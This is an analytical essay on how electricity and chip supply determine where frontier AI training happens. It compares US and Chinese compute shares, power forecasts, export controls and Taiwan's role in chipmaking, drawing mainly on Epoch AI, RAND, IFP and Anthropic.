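# Electricity, chips and the location of frontier AI training: how computing power concentrates in a few countries and what that means for national security

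## What frontier training needs and where the computing power is

Frontier training is the development of the most capable AI models of the day, through large training runs and the many experiments that prepare for them. It takes hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and as much electricity as a city. For example, Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles, according to *AI energy use* by Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates how much computing power exists and who has it. Most of the computing capacity for frontier training is in the United States. Whether it stays there may depend on how fast American power companies can connect new sites.

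For example, a company might have 100,000 chips and a plot of land in the United States, but the local utility cannot supply the site for four years. By then, newer chips will do far more work for the same money. A developer in another country can offer a building with power next year. The company can wait, generate its own electricity, split the chips among smaller American sites, or send them abroad. If many companies send their chips abroad, the United States will lose training capacity and may lose some control over the technology. Analysts disagree about how likely this is and how much it would harm national security.

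### Training, inference and distance

The computing power that AI runs on is usually called compute. Analysts measure it in arithmetic operations, in chips, or in the electricity the chips draw. Because chips differ a great deal, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion uses peak ratings, and real performance varies with the task.

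Developers use compute for training and inference. In training, chips run a model on enormous amounts of data, measure the error in its output, and repeatedly make small adjustments to its weights (the numbers that make up the model). In inference, they run the trained model to answer requests or carry out tasks. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly equally between inference and research and development. Final training runs probably made up less than half of the research and development share, since experiments used more compute than final runs did in 2024. Counting only the final runs would therefore understate how much compute frontier training needs.

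Chips in a training run have to exchange intermediate results continually, so builders usually pack them into one place with very fast links. No customer is waiting for an answer during the run, and the developer can copy the resulting file of weights to inference sites anywhere, so a training site can be wherever there is power, such as West Texas or the Persian Gulf. Inference has more reason to be near users because distance adds delay, although a fraction of a second matters little when the task takes an hour.

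The engineers can also be far from the chips. Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and computing power, said in a discussion of smuggling and foreign data centers in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that an AI chip, unlike a missile, can be used remotely. An American company can therefore use chips in Malaysia, and so can a Chinese company that could not lawfully bring the same chips home.

Frontier training may become less dependent on a single large site. Epoch AI has sketched a 10 GW training run across a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometers, though it expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first. If such runs prove practical, a company that can't get enough power in one place could use power from many places in its own country.

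### From chips to megawatts

Stargate Abilene, a campus in Texas that serves OpenAI, shows how chips translate into electricity. Its first phase has about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. In its list of large clusters, Epoch AI puts comparable sites with 150,000 GB200s at about 360 MW, which is 2.4 kilowatts a chip. So:

100,000 chips × 2.4 kW = 240,000 kW = 240 MW

The result is consistent with the site's known power capacity, which was over 200 MW by December 2025, with about 300 MW in operation by April 2026. The 2.4 kilowatts include much more than the chip's own consumption. Processors use about 40% of the power in an AI data center, and the rest goes to other server components, networking, cooling and electrical losses.

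The same list rates a GB200 at about 2.5 H100s, which makes Abilene's first phase equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, each using a little under one kilowatt. OpenAI's whole fleet had nearly the same ratio at the end of 2025, with 1.9 GW for an estimated 1.7 million H100-equivalents. A gigawatt therefore powers roughly a million H100-equivalents for chips of that generation. Epoch AI estimates that a developer with that many could carry out dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4 (OpenAI's leading model of 2023) at the same time.

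Computing power per watt improves by about 40% a year as hardware becomes more efficient. The record for computing power in a single AI data center has therefore grown faster than the record for electrical power since 2024, doubling every seven months, according to Epoch AI, rather than every ten.

AI data centers worldwide had about 30 GW of power capacity in the last quarter of 2025, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gave a much lower figure of "over 10 gigawatts" for the power needed by all AI chips sold so far. The two figures are compatible if the lower one covers only the chips and they account for about 40% of the total capacity, or 12 GW.

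Time to power is the time from a data center's approval until its first chips run on a working electricity supply. In the United States, a data center can spend much of that time in the interconnection queue, the waiting list of power plants and large users that want to connect to the grid. Behind-the-meter power is electricity that a data center generates on site and uses without sending it through the public grid, so the owner can start operating before the data center reaches the front of the queue.

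### Where the chips stand

A country's share of the world's compute can mean the share of chips located there, owned by its companies, or used by its companies. For example, the Colossus 1 data center is in Memphis, Tennessee, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) owns it, and Anthropic rents it. The distinction has little political weight here because the site, owner and user are all in the United States. It matters much more in Abu Dhabi, where the Emirati company G42 is to build a campus that American companies will help operate, with OpenAI among the users.

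According to the newest estimate, in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 27, 2026), 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The American share is growing, and reached 78% of the compute added in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, an article for the Taiwanese outlet Sun Media (商傳媒). China's share is higher by number of chips, at about 18%, but it relies more on less powerful ones.

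Nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, the step that turns bare silicon into a finished part, so customs records can show where they go next. Epoch AI's method combines these records with data on domestic production.

Customs records can miss smuggled chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz interprets this gap as a likely sign of smuggling. Epoch AI separately estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents, about 3% of the world's stock, were smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the customs estimate missed all of these chips, China's share would be closer to 13% than 10%, or closer to 18% at the top of the range. The United States would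 still lead in either case. Neither figure includes the compute that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

An older method gives almost the same US share. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) listed known clusters and found 75% of their performance in the United States and 15% in China. That list covered only 10–20% of the world's capacity, and the Federal Reserve (2026), whose staff used Epoch's cluster data, treats the Chinese entries as lower bounds. The US share is fairly reliable because two methods with different gaps both put it at roughly three quarters, but the Chinese share is much less certain.

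These shares could change quickly, because most AI chips are new. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025, so about two thirds of what existed at the end of that year was less than twelve months old. The computing power sold each quarter has kept growing since then, rising about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The American share was rising up to mid-2026, but it would fall visibly within a year or two if American sites could no longer take new chips.

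### Who owns them

Epoch AI estimates that five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter. The 71% is a measure of ownership, separate from the 72% of compute located in the United States. It includes chips that Microsoft owns in Sweden, for example, but not chips in New Jersey owned by CoreWeave, a smaller American cloud company.

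Customs records don't show who owns the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* relies on company disclosures and analysts' estimates of who bought chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon. It misses some owners, and its coverage before 2023 is thin. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share of ownership at just over 5%, about half of China's share by location. The two estimates cover different periods, and chips with no traceable owner may account for some of the gap.

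A company is subject to the government of the country where it has its headquarters, but its facilities abroad are also subject to the governments of the countries where they stand. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) compares the positions that 47 countries and territories hold in the AI supply chain through their companies with those located on their territory, and finds that the two often differ. Switzerland has nine positions through its companies and one on its territory, while Vietnam has one through its companies and four on its territory. The report cautions that neither link is enough to give a government control. If an American company owns a data center abroad, the US government can give orders to the company, but the host state has authority over the police, the land and the power lines.

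### Who uses them

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it, mostly from the hyperscalers, and the hyperscalers in turn keep much of their compute for other purposes, such as choosing what people see on Instagram. Epoch AI therefore estimates use separately. These are its figures for December 2025, in H100-equivalents:

| Developer | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
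| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chip makers had sold about 20 million by then, but chips take time to install. If the lag is three months, about 16 million were running and the five developers used 38% of them. If it is six months, only 12 million were running and the developers used 51%. Epoch AI's description of the share as "less than half" is therefore probably right, but it depends on how quickly chips are installed. The rest of the computing power probably went to smaller developers, openly available models, image and video generation, and recommender systems.

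OpenAI's number is the most reliable because the company has disclosed the power capacity of its data centers: 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. For the others, Epoch AI relies on spending, press reports and known sites, and for Google and Meta it must also guess how much of the parent company's computing power the AI laboratory gets. The table leaves out Chinese developers, which Epoch AI has not yet covered. It also leaves out the chips that cloud companies such as Microsoft use to serve OpenAI's models to their own customers, which might add a quarter to OpenAI's total.

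These estimates don't show what share of frontier training takes place in each country, but they allow a rough guess at the total. At OpenAI's ratio of power to compute, the five developers together used about 6.7 GW. If all of them devoted half of that to research and training, as OpenAI did, frontier training took a little over 3 GW at the end of 2025, about a tenth of the world's AI power capacity. A few very large campuses could hold that much, and the one planned for Abu Dhabi would have 5 GW by itself. But the need will be far greater by the time such a campus is finished. OpenAI's internal forecast for its own data centers in 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts.

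### Four views

Some analysts expect electricity to determine where companies train models. They think chips will go to whoever can power them soonest, and that slow American grids will push them abroad. Others expect chip supply to matter more, because there are too few chips for power to be the main limit. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls chip production "a binding constraint" on the buildout.

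The other two views concern what governments should aim for. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that democracies should build up computing capacity together. Others disagree and would keep frontier training in the United States, where the government can guard the sites and no host state can interfere with them.

Five questions of fact divide these camps:

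- How far does electricity really limit the American buildout?
- When power comes late, do companies take their training abroad, or do they find another way at home?
- Can China, which has electricity in plenty but makes far fewer advanced chips, turn that electricity into training capacity?
- How exposed are sites abroad to theft, seizure and attack?
- How much power does a state gain from having training capacity on its soil, when the owners and users may be foreign?

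Export controls complicate every answer, because a country with ample electricity may still need an American license before the chips can arrive.

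## The view that electricity will decide where models are trained

Analysts who hold this view point out that AI companies want several times more power every few years. American utilities, regulators and equipment makers are used to much slower growth, because the country's electricity demand grew by less than 1% a year for two decades.

The view has two versions. In one, American companies build their next training sites in places with spare power, such as the Persian Gulf or Brazil. In the other, China uses its enormous electricity supply to take the lead in AI. Either could happen without the other. Delays in getting power from the American grid might lead companies to train models in Abu Dhabi without helping China, and China might catch up even if American companies kept all their training in the United States.

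### How a training run reaches several gigawatts

The compute used for frontier training has grown four- to fivefold a year. The power has grown more slowly, because newer chips do more work per watt and because developers let runs last longer, which spreads the same operations over more days. After dividing by both factors, Epoch AI gets growth in power of 2.2-fold a year. The largest runs had passed 100 MW by 2025, so five more years at that rate give:

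100 MW × 2.2⁵ ≈ 5,200 MW = 5.2 GW

Epoch AI forecasts that a single training run in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 GW. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, opens with a version of the forecast.

RAND, an American research organization, had published a similar forecast in January 2025. In *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth*, Pilz, Mahmood and Heim estimated that a training run at a single site might need as much as 1 GW of power in 2028 and 8 GW in 2030, according to the key findings reprinted in TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025*. That eightfold rise in two years is about 2.8-fold a year, which is close to the growth in power that would result if compute grew fourfold a year, chips became 40% more efficient each year and runs did not get longer.

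The RAND forecast for all AI data centers together extrapolates the growth in chip supply. RAND's *How Much Power Will AI Systems Need?* (2025), the newsletter that announced the report, projects 10 GW of extra capacity in 2025 alone, and a total of 68 GW by 2027 and 327 GW by 2030. All data centers worldwide, including those not used for AI, had 88 GW in 2022.

Developers can reduce the power a training run draws by using fewer chips for longer, but the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, found in 2024 that this has limits. GPT-4 took about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, but OpenAI trained it on a cluster only six times as fast, because the run lasted 95 days instead of 15 and the chips spent more of their time on useful work. IFP found that once a run takes more than about 14 months, the developer would have done better to start later with better chips and software.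 Longer runs and fuller use of the chips could together provide at most an 11-fold increase in compute without a faster cluster. With compute growing fivefold a year, that would cover 18 months of growth. After that, developers need more chips, and IFP expected the largest clusters of 2030 to have about a million of them and use around 5 GW.

### Why training might leave the United States

A 5 GW cluster is hard to build anywhere, so IFP's argument that training will move abroad depends on comparing total power demand with American supply. IFP expected AI data centers worldwide to need more than 130 GW of additional power by 2030, while forecasts showed American generation growing by only 30 GW. It also thought an even split between training and inference was probably the most efficient, which would mean about 65 GW of the new capacity for training. Even if the United States gave all 30 GW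 to training, leaving nothing for inference, factories or homes, more than half of the new training capacity would have to go elsewhere.

IFP cited companies that were already looking abroad. Scala, an American-owned data center firm, had pitched a 5 GW campus in Brazil for AI work that the United States could not power. BlackRock was raising a $30 billion fund with an Emirati state investor, partly because it expected "severe capacity bottlenecks".

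Forecasts of demand were very uncertain. Those collected by IFP put AI's electricity demand at 60% to 330% of the expected growth in American generation. At the low end, that growth could have powered every new AI data center in the world. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes the wide range of such forecasts to hardware, algorithms, business strategy and the power supply, and cites DeepSeek's sudden efficiency gains as an example of the surprises to expect.

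Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) estimated that the American AI sector would need at least 50 GW of power by 2028. Anthropic expected to use a 2 GW data center for a single training run in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028. Four or five American frontier companies would each need 5 GW, or 20 to 25 GW in total, and inference would take at least as much again. A gigawatt-scale site takes up to two years to build, so developers needed permits by 2026. But connecting a power plant to the grid typically took four to six years, and new transmission lines had taken more than ten on average.

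Anthropic wrote the report to get those rules changed, and as a buyer of power it would benefit. Anthropic rejects the idea that the United States cannot build fast enough, and the report is best read as a warning about what happens if nothing is done. RAND also reached a conditional conclusion, that failure to remove the bottlenecks "may compel" companies to relocate. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described the American lead as fragile in 2026, with grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition all tightening while Gulf states offered energy and capital. It also noted that American projects still move faster than those in most other countries, which weakens the argument that they will leave in search of speed.

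### The forecasts against the record

These forecasts are now between one and two years old, so they can be compared with what companies have built.

| Forecast | Where things stand |
|---|---|
| RAND: up to 1 GW for a run in one location by 2028 | The largest site reached about 1.04 GW in October 2026 |
| RAND: 68 GW for AI worldwide by 2027 | About 30 GW at the end of 2025, or 54 GW a year later at recent growth |
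| Anthropic: 2 GW for one run in 2027 and 5 GW in 2028 | The largest single sites due are 1.5 GW in February 2027 and 2.3 GW in May 2028 |
| Anthropic: at least 50 GW for American AI by 2028 | About 22 GW at the end of 2025, and on course for 50 GW during 2027 |
| IFP: most new AI capacity may go outside the United States | 78% of the compute added in the first half of 2026 was in the United States |

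Some of these entries are rough calculations. The 30 GW is Epoch AI's estimate of power capacity worldwide, and the 22 GW is 72% of that, based on the American share of compute. If computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and chips become 40% more efficient each year, the power needed grows about 1.8-fold a year. The American figure would then pass 50 GW well before the end of 2027.

So total demand has grown at least as fast as RAND and Anthropic expected. The prediction that a shortage of American power would push chips abroad has held up less well, because the United States has so far absorbed most of the growth. If IFP's forecast of new generation is right, this can't last. At 1.8-fold growth, American AI would need about 17 GW more power in 2026 and another 31 GW in 2027, which is more than all the new generation that IFP expected by 2030. Either American supply is growing faster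 than the 2024 forecasts predicted, partly through power plants at data centers, or chips will start going elsewhere within about a year.

Epoch AI ranks AI data centers by IT power, the power available to chips, servers and networking, without cooling. Google's campus in Papillion, Nebraska, held the record in August 2024 with 237 MW. In June 2026 the record belonged to Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Tennessee, with 946 MW. A line fitted through the six records in between rises 2.3-fold a year, or a doubling every ten months. By November the leader was New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, with 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. New Carlisle shows that a company can assemble 1 GW in one place two years before RAND's date, but a site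 may host several jobs at once, so its size does not prove that anyone has done a 1 GW training run.

Growth looks slower over the next two years. If the ten-month trend continued, a site of about 4.5 GW would open by May 2028, close to Anthropic's 5 GW. The largest site that Epoch AI has found under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, is half that size. A separate trend fitted to the sites that have not yet opened shows their size growing only 1.5-fold a year.

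The slowdown could be the first sign of the power shortage that IFP and Anthropic predicted. It could also mean that companies have chosen to link several sites, or that nobody has yet announced the largest projects for 2028. Epoch AI calls the evidence weak because there were only six records, each power estimate has a one-in-five chance of being off by more than a factor of 1.4, and there is no slowdown at the lower growth rates consistent with those errors. Every past and projected record-holder is in the United States. Epoch AI covers the United States best and may have missed a large site elsewhere, but a one-gigawatt campus abroad would be hard to hide from satellites.

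Newer proposals give more support to the idea that training will move abroad. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers* (2026) tracks plans for data centers above 100 MW. North America had 80% of the planned power in proposals from 2025 and 64% in those from the first half of 2026, while the share of Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from 14% to 21%. Many proposals never get built, and some are for data centers that won't be used to train models. Still, a move abroad would appear in proposals years before it changed where chips are located.

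### China's electricity

China used 10,368 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 5% more than the year before, according to S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026). *AI for AI* (2026), a paper by Princeton researchers, puts American data centers' use at just over 200 TWh, or 4.8% of national demand, which implies that the United States used about 4,200 TWh in total. China's increase of about 490 TWh was more than twice what all American data centers used.

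The gap in new power plants is even wider. Anthropic put the capacity added in 2024 at more than 400 GW in China and "several dozen gigawatts" in the United States. Mercom India's *China Installed 1.2 TW of Solar, 650 GW of Wind Capacity* reports, from official statistics, that China added 543 GW in 2025, including 311 GW of solar and 119 GW of wind. By the end of October 2026, China's total generating capacity was 4,160 GW, up 10.9% in a year, according to Xinhua's *截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量达41.6亿千瓦* (2026).

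But growth has slowed. China's capacity was 3,890 GW at the end of 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 5 February 2026* (2026), so it grew by about 270 GW in the first ten months of 2026. It grew by 398 GW in the same months of 2025, according to CEEP-BIT's *Weekly Energy News*, a bulletin of the Beijing Institute of Technology.

Some published figures are much smaller. *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight*, a RAND working paper by Kalra, Wang and Arciniegas Rueda (2025), puts China's additions since 2010 at an average of 50 GW a year and America's at about 1 GW. The Chinese figure is far too low for the rated capacity of new plants, but it makes sense as growth in average output. China added 490 TWh in 2025, which averages 56 GW over the 8,760 hours of a year. Average output is the better measure for a data center, which runs day and night, and China is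 far ahead of America on that measure too.

China also builds long-distance transmission lines faster than the United States. Kalra and colleagues compare two lines. Chinese state companies built the 1,287-mile, 7.2 GW line from Jinping to Sunan in under three years. TransWest Express, which is to carry 3 GW over 732 miles from Wyoming to the American Southwest, took more than 15 years to get from proposal to groundbreaking. By the end of 2025, China had completed 46 ultra-high-voltage projects totaling more than 62,000 km, according to REN21's *2026 China Case Study* (2026).

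The government also moves demand for electricity closer to the supply. Since 2022 its "East Data, West Computing" program has steered data centers toward hubs in regions with cheap electricity, such as Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Guizhou. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that these three regions were offering subsidies that cut power bills by up to half for some large data centers that used Chinese chips.

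China can add power quickly at a single site. In Epoch AI's data, a site at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia, which VNET owns and ByteDance uses, went from 38 MW in July 2025 to 221 MW in December. New Carlisle had 626 MW that month. China's grid is more than twice the size of America's, but the country did not yet have the largest sites.

China's power system probably has a good deal of spare capacity. The average Chinese power plant ran for 2,406 hours in the first ten months of 2026, 214 fewer than a year earlier, according to Yicai's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (2026). If all plants had run for as many hours as before, their extra output would have averaged almost 120 GW, four times the power capacity of all the world's AI data centers at the end of 2025. The true reserve is smaller because solar panels produce nothing at night, so each new one lowers the average without leaving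 any spare power. Plants that can run at any hour are a better guide. Thermal capacity, mostly coal, grew by 6% in 2025, or about 85 GW, to just over 1,500 GW.

Chinese state media present the country's generating capacity as a matter of national standing. When capacity passed 4,000 GW, Xinhua's *China's installed power generation capacity exceeds 4 billion kilowatts* (2026) reported that China ranked first in the world and that non-fossil sources had grown from 25% of the total in 2010 to 62%.

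American analysts put more weight on the political system behind the numbers. Anthropic contrasts China's construction permits, which typically take three to six months, with American reviews that take years. Kalra and colleagues argue that market data understate what China can do, because the state can build lines that no investor would pay for and then order eastern provinces to buy the power. They make the same argument about the Gulf monarchies. The Gulf example is weak, however, because Saudi Arabia has scaled back parts of Neom, its planned desert city, after costs rose and private investors stayed away.

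### What has to be true

A country's total electricity supply helps a developer only if the power can reach the data center. Nearly half of China's generating capacity is wind and solar, and the grid cannot always carry what the western provinces generate, so some of it is wasted. Kalra and colleagues also describe China's supply as less reliable than America's. Data centers built beside wind farms don't need long-distance transmission, but they still need coal plants or batteries for calm nights.

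National totals understate the problem in the United States because developers want to build in the same few places. AI's 22 GW at the end of 2025 was under 5% of the country's average electricity use, but a developer in Texas can still wait years for power. *AI for AI* reports about 100 GW of planned data centers in Texas, more than in Virginia and Utah combined. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texan grid, has forecast 33 GW of new demand from data centers and cryptocurrency mining by 2031, on a system where demand has so far peaked at 91 GW.

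For electricity to decide where models are trained, power must also be scarcer than chips. A company with idle chips and no electricity has a reason to move them to Abu Dhabi, but a faster grid connection doesn't help a company that is still waiting for chips. A gigawatt runs roughly a million H100-equivalents of a recent American design, so the thermal plants that China added in 2025 could power about 85 million. Chip makers had sold only about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of that year. China already had more electricity than its chips could use, so another hundred gigawatts would not have allowed it any more training runs.

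## The view that chips will decide

Other analysts think advanced chips are scarcer than electricity and will therefore decide where companies train frontier models. They argue that a company with chips will find power because it can pay almost any price for it, while a country with spare power may be unable to get chips at any price. They expect slow American grids to cause delays and raise costs, but they don't expect the lead to pass to whichever country has the most electricity.

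### What a data center costs

Chips, servers and networking make up about 80% of the capital cost of a new AI data center, according to Bank of America, or about 70% in Epoch AI's breakdown. Land, buildings, cooling and electrical equipment make up the rest. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy cite both figures in their Carnegie paper, and they also built a financial model of a 100 MW data center. In the model, an American site pays 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh) and earns nearly $200 million a month once it is fully running. If it draws full power all year, its electricity costs:

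100,000 kW × 8,760 hours × $0.075 ≈ $66 million

Revenue over the same year is about $2.4 billion, so electricity costs less than 3% of revenue. The share is higher under less favorable assumptions, but Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that it is generally below 10% in the United States. The hardware costs far more than the electricity because owners replace it every three to six years. Even assuming higher power costs, the investment research firm New Street Research estimates that chips and servers lose about seven times as much value each year as their owner spends on electricity.

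The model also gives a rough estimate of how much a chip owner could bid for power. Doubling the price of electricity takes $441 million off the data center's lifetime value of roughly $10 billion, and the loss grows in proportion to the price. The price could therefore rise more than twentyfold, to over $1.50 per kWh, before the project became worthless, whereas most factories would close at a much lower price.

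This argument holds only while chips are scarce. At the model's assumed rent of $10 an hour for each GB200 chip, 5% more revenue adds about 8.5% to the data center's value. If a fall in revenue reduces the value at the same rate, halving the rent would remove 85% of the value, and the owner could then afford only about a fourfold rise in the price of power.

A high bid also doesn't help if nobody can deliver the power in time. A one-year delay costs the model's data center $543 million, more than it would lose if its electricity price doubled. This is the best argument for the electricity view, and it follows from the same cost structure. But chip owners can often pay more for a faster supply. If gas turbines at the site cost twice as much as assumed in the model, the data center loses $168 million in value, less than a third of the cost of a year's delay.

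### Why chip production is slow to expand

Making an AI chip takes three steps, as IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* explains. A company such as Nvidia designs the chip. A factory prints the circuits on silicon wafers and cuts the wafers into dies. A packaging plant then joins the dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. On Nvidia's H100, six memory stacks surround the processor.

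Very few companies can do this work. The most advanced factories use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print tiny circuits with light of very short wavelength, and only ASML in the Netherlands has managed to build them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging, using a process called CoWoS. Most high-bandwidth memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Developers who can't get grid power can try gas turbines, or solar panels with batteries, but they have no similar alternative to high-bandwidth memory.

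The scarcest component has changed. Packaging was the main bottleneck from late 2024 to early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip components explorer*. By 2026 the shortage had reached wafer production and memory. Huxiu's *AI芯片荒蔓延，或成中美科技角力最大变量* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business site, reports that TSMC was running its 3-nanometer lines above their rated capacity and that customers had booked all of its next-generation capacity until 2028. SK Hynix thought the memory shortage might last until 2030. One reason for the shortage is that a gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory takes three to four times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary memory.

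For a while, AI companies could get more chips by outbidding other customers, but some parts of the supply chain now have hardly any other customers. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory by value, but only about 12% of advanced logic production. They can still take wafers from the makers of phone processors, though Apple is already short of wafers. To get much more packaging and memory, they need new production lines.

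A new advanced factory takes two to four years to build, and sometimes longer. Manufacturers hesitate to build because memory makers lost a lot of money when they overbuilt in the past. TSMC invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though ChatGPT had already set off the boom. It has since raised its capital spending to near the top of a range of $52–56 billion, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. Epoch AI's *AI chip components* puts the four designers' spending on all their AI chip components in 2025 at about the same amount, $53 billion. Much of the new capacity will not produce chips for years.

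Chip supply is still growing faster than the electricity grid of any large country. But Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) finds that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the world's capacity for inference. So chips can stay scarce even while factories make far more of them every year.

### From more chips to better models

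The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario in which China stays three to six months behind the United States through 2028. The group's *Why America Wins* gives compute as the reason. The group estimated that the United States had about 75% of advanced AI chips in 2024, China 15% and everyone else 10%, and it expected these shares to stay about the same through 2027. In 2025, Chinese companies were spending a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones and, because of export controls, paying about 60% more for the same computing power. Their spending therefore bought about 16% as much computing power, which would keep the gap at about five to one. So far the forecast has been right about the American share and slightly too high for China, whose share is closer to 10%.

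In this scenario, a fivefold advantage gives a lead of only a few months because American companies divide their chips among many rival projects. The group assumed that China would combine two thirds of its chips in one national project with 10% of the world's compute, while the leading American company would have 15–20%. Researchers would also keep copying each other's methods across borders.

The group gives energy a small part in its argument. It calls the need for energy "downstream" of the need for chips, since a country needs power only for the chips it has, and it expects the United States to find enough power through 2028. The group also doubts that China could make up for a shortage of chips by adding researchers, because the researchers would need computing power to test their ideas. In its model, a research workforce a thousand times larger, with every member as good as the best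 human researchers, speeds up progress only 25-fold.

The forecast depends on when AI starts greatly speeding up its own development, which the group expects in 2027 or 2028. If that happens only in the 2030s, the group thinks China will be in a strong position, with more electricity and, by then, large numbers of chips from its own factories.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two possible futures. In the first, the United States tightens export controls and stops Chinese companies from distilling American models (training their own models on the outputs), and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028. In the second, the loopholes stay open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic grants that China has "abundant and cheap energy" but argues that it lacks the chips to use it. The company's 2025 warning about American power shortages is compatible with this argument,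 since electricity could limit how much American companies build while chips limit whether Chinese companies can compete.

Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If the compute used for frontier training keeps growing about 4.5-fold a year, it will grow 11-fold in 19 months, which is in the middle of Anthropic's range. But the calculation assumes that the whole difference in chips becomes a lead in time. The same calculation gives a 13-month lead for the AI Futures Project's five-to-one ratio, but the group expects a lead of only three to six months because of the copying and the divided American effort. Anthropic's longer lead therefore depends on stopping Chinese developers from copying as well as on limiting their chips.

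Other defenders of export controls also start from the shortage of chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* cites experts who think the gap between American and Chinese models would be narrower without the controls. Analysts at the Institute for Progress, which had warned that American power shortages could send chips abroad, also want to keep the best chips out of China. They distinguish between American companies placing chips in a friendly country and Chinese companies getting them. American policy is unsettled, and Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes a choice between making deals with China and enforcing the controls strictly.

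Chinese models are surprisingly close to American ones if chips matter so much. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that most observers measure the American lead in months, and that Chinese companies appeared to narrow it after May 2026, for example with Moonshot's Kimi K3 model in July. Anthropic attributes this to Chinese developers smuggling chips, remotely using chips in Southeast Asia, and distilling American models. There is good evidence for all three. But no result could count against the theory if a wide gap is taken as proof that compute decides and a narrow one as proof that export controls leak. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares Anthropic's confidence to religious dogma. Anthropic would also benefit if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips.

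RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year. It argued that this would matter less than it seemed, because the country with far more chips can use AI throughout its economy. This is a good argument for the value of chips, but it weakens the claim that they decide where frontier training happens. If a country can match the best models with a fraction of the compute, it needs a large supply of chips mainly for inference.

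If chips decide where frontier AI is trained, a country with spare electricity would get a training site only on terms that the United States accepted. When American officials considered letting the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 or more advanced Nvidia chips a year, they discussed where the chips would be located, who would operate them and what conditions would apply. CEPA argues that governments should treat such decisions more like agreements on military bases than like ordinary export licenses. But it warns that a country that cannot supply gigawatts of power will lose its advantage however many chips it has.

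### The dependence on Taiwan

The American lead in chips depends on factories in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. In 2022 Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity for the most complex logic chips and the United States had none, according to ITIF (2025), an American technology think tank. The AI Futures Project counts the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC as within the American sphere of influence, but its essay does not discuss a Chinese invasion.

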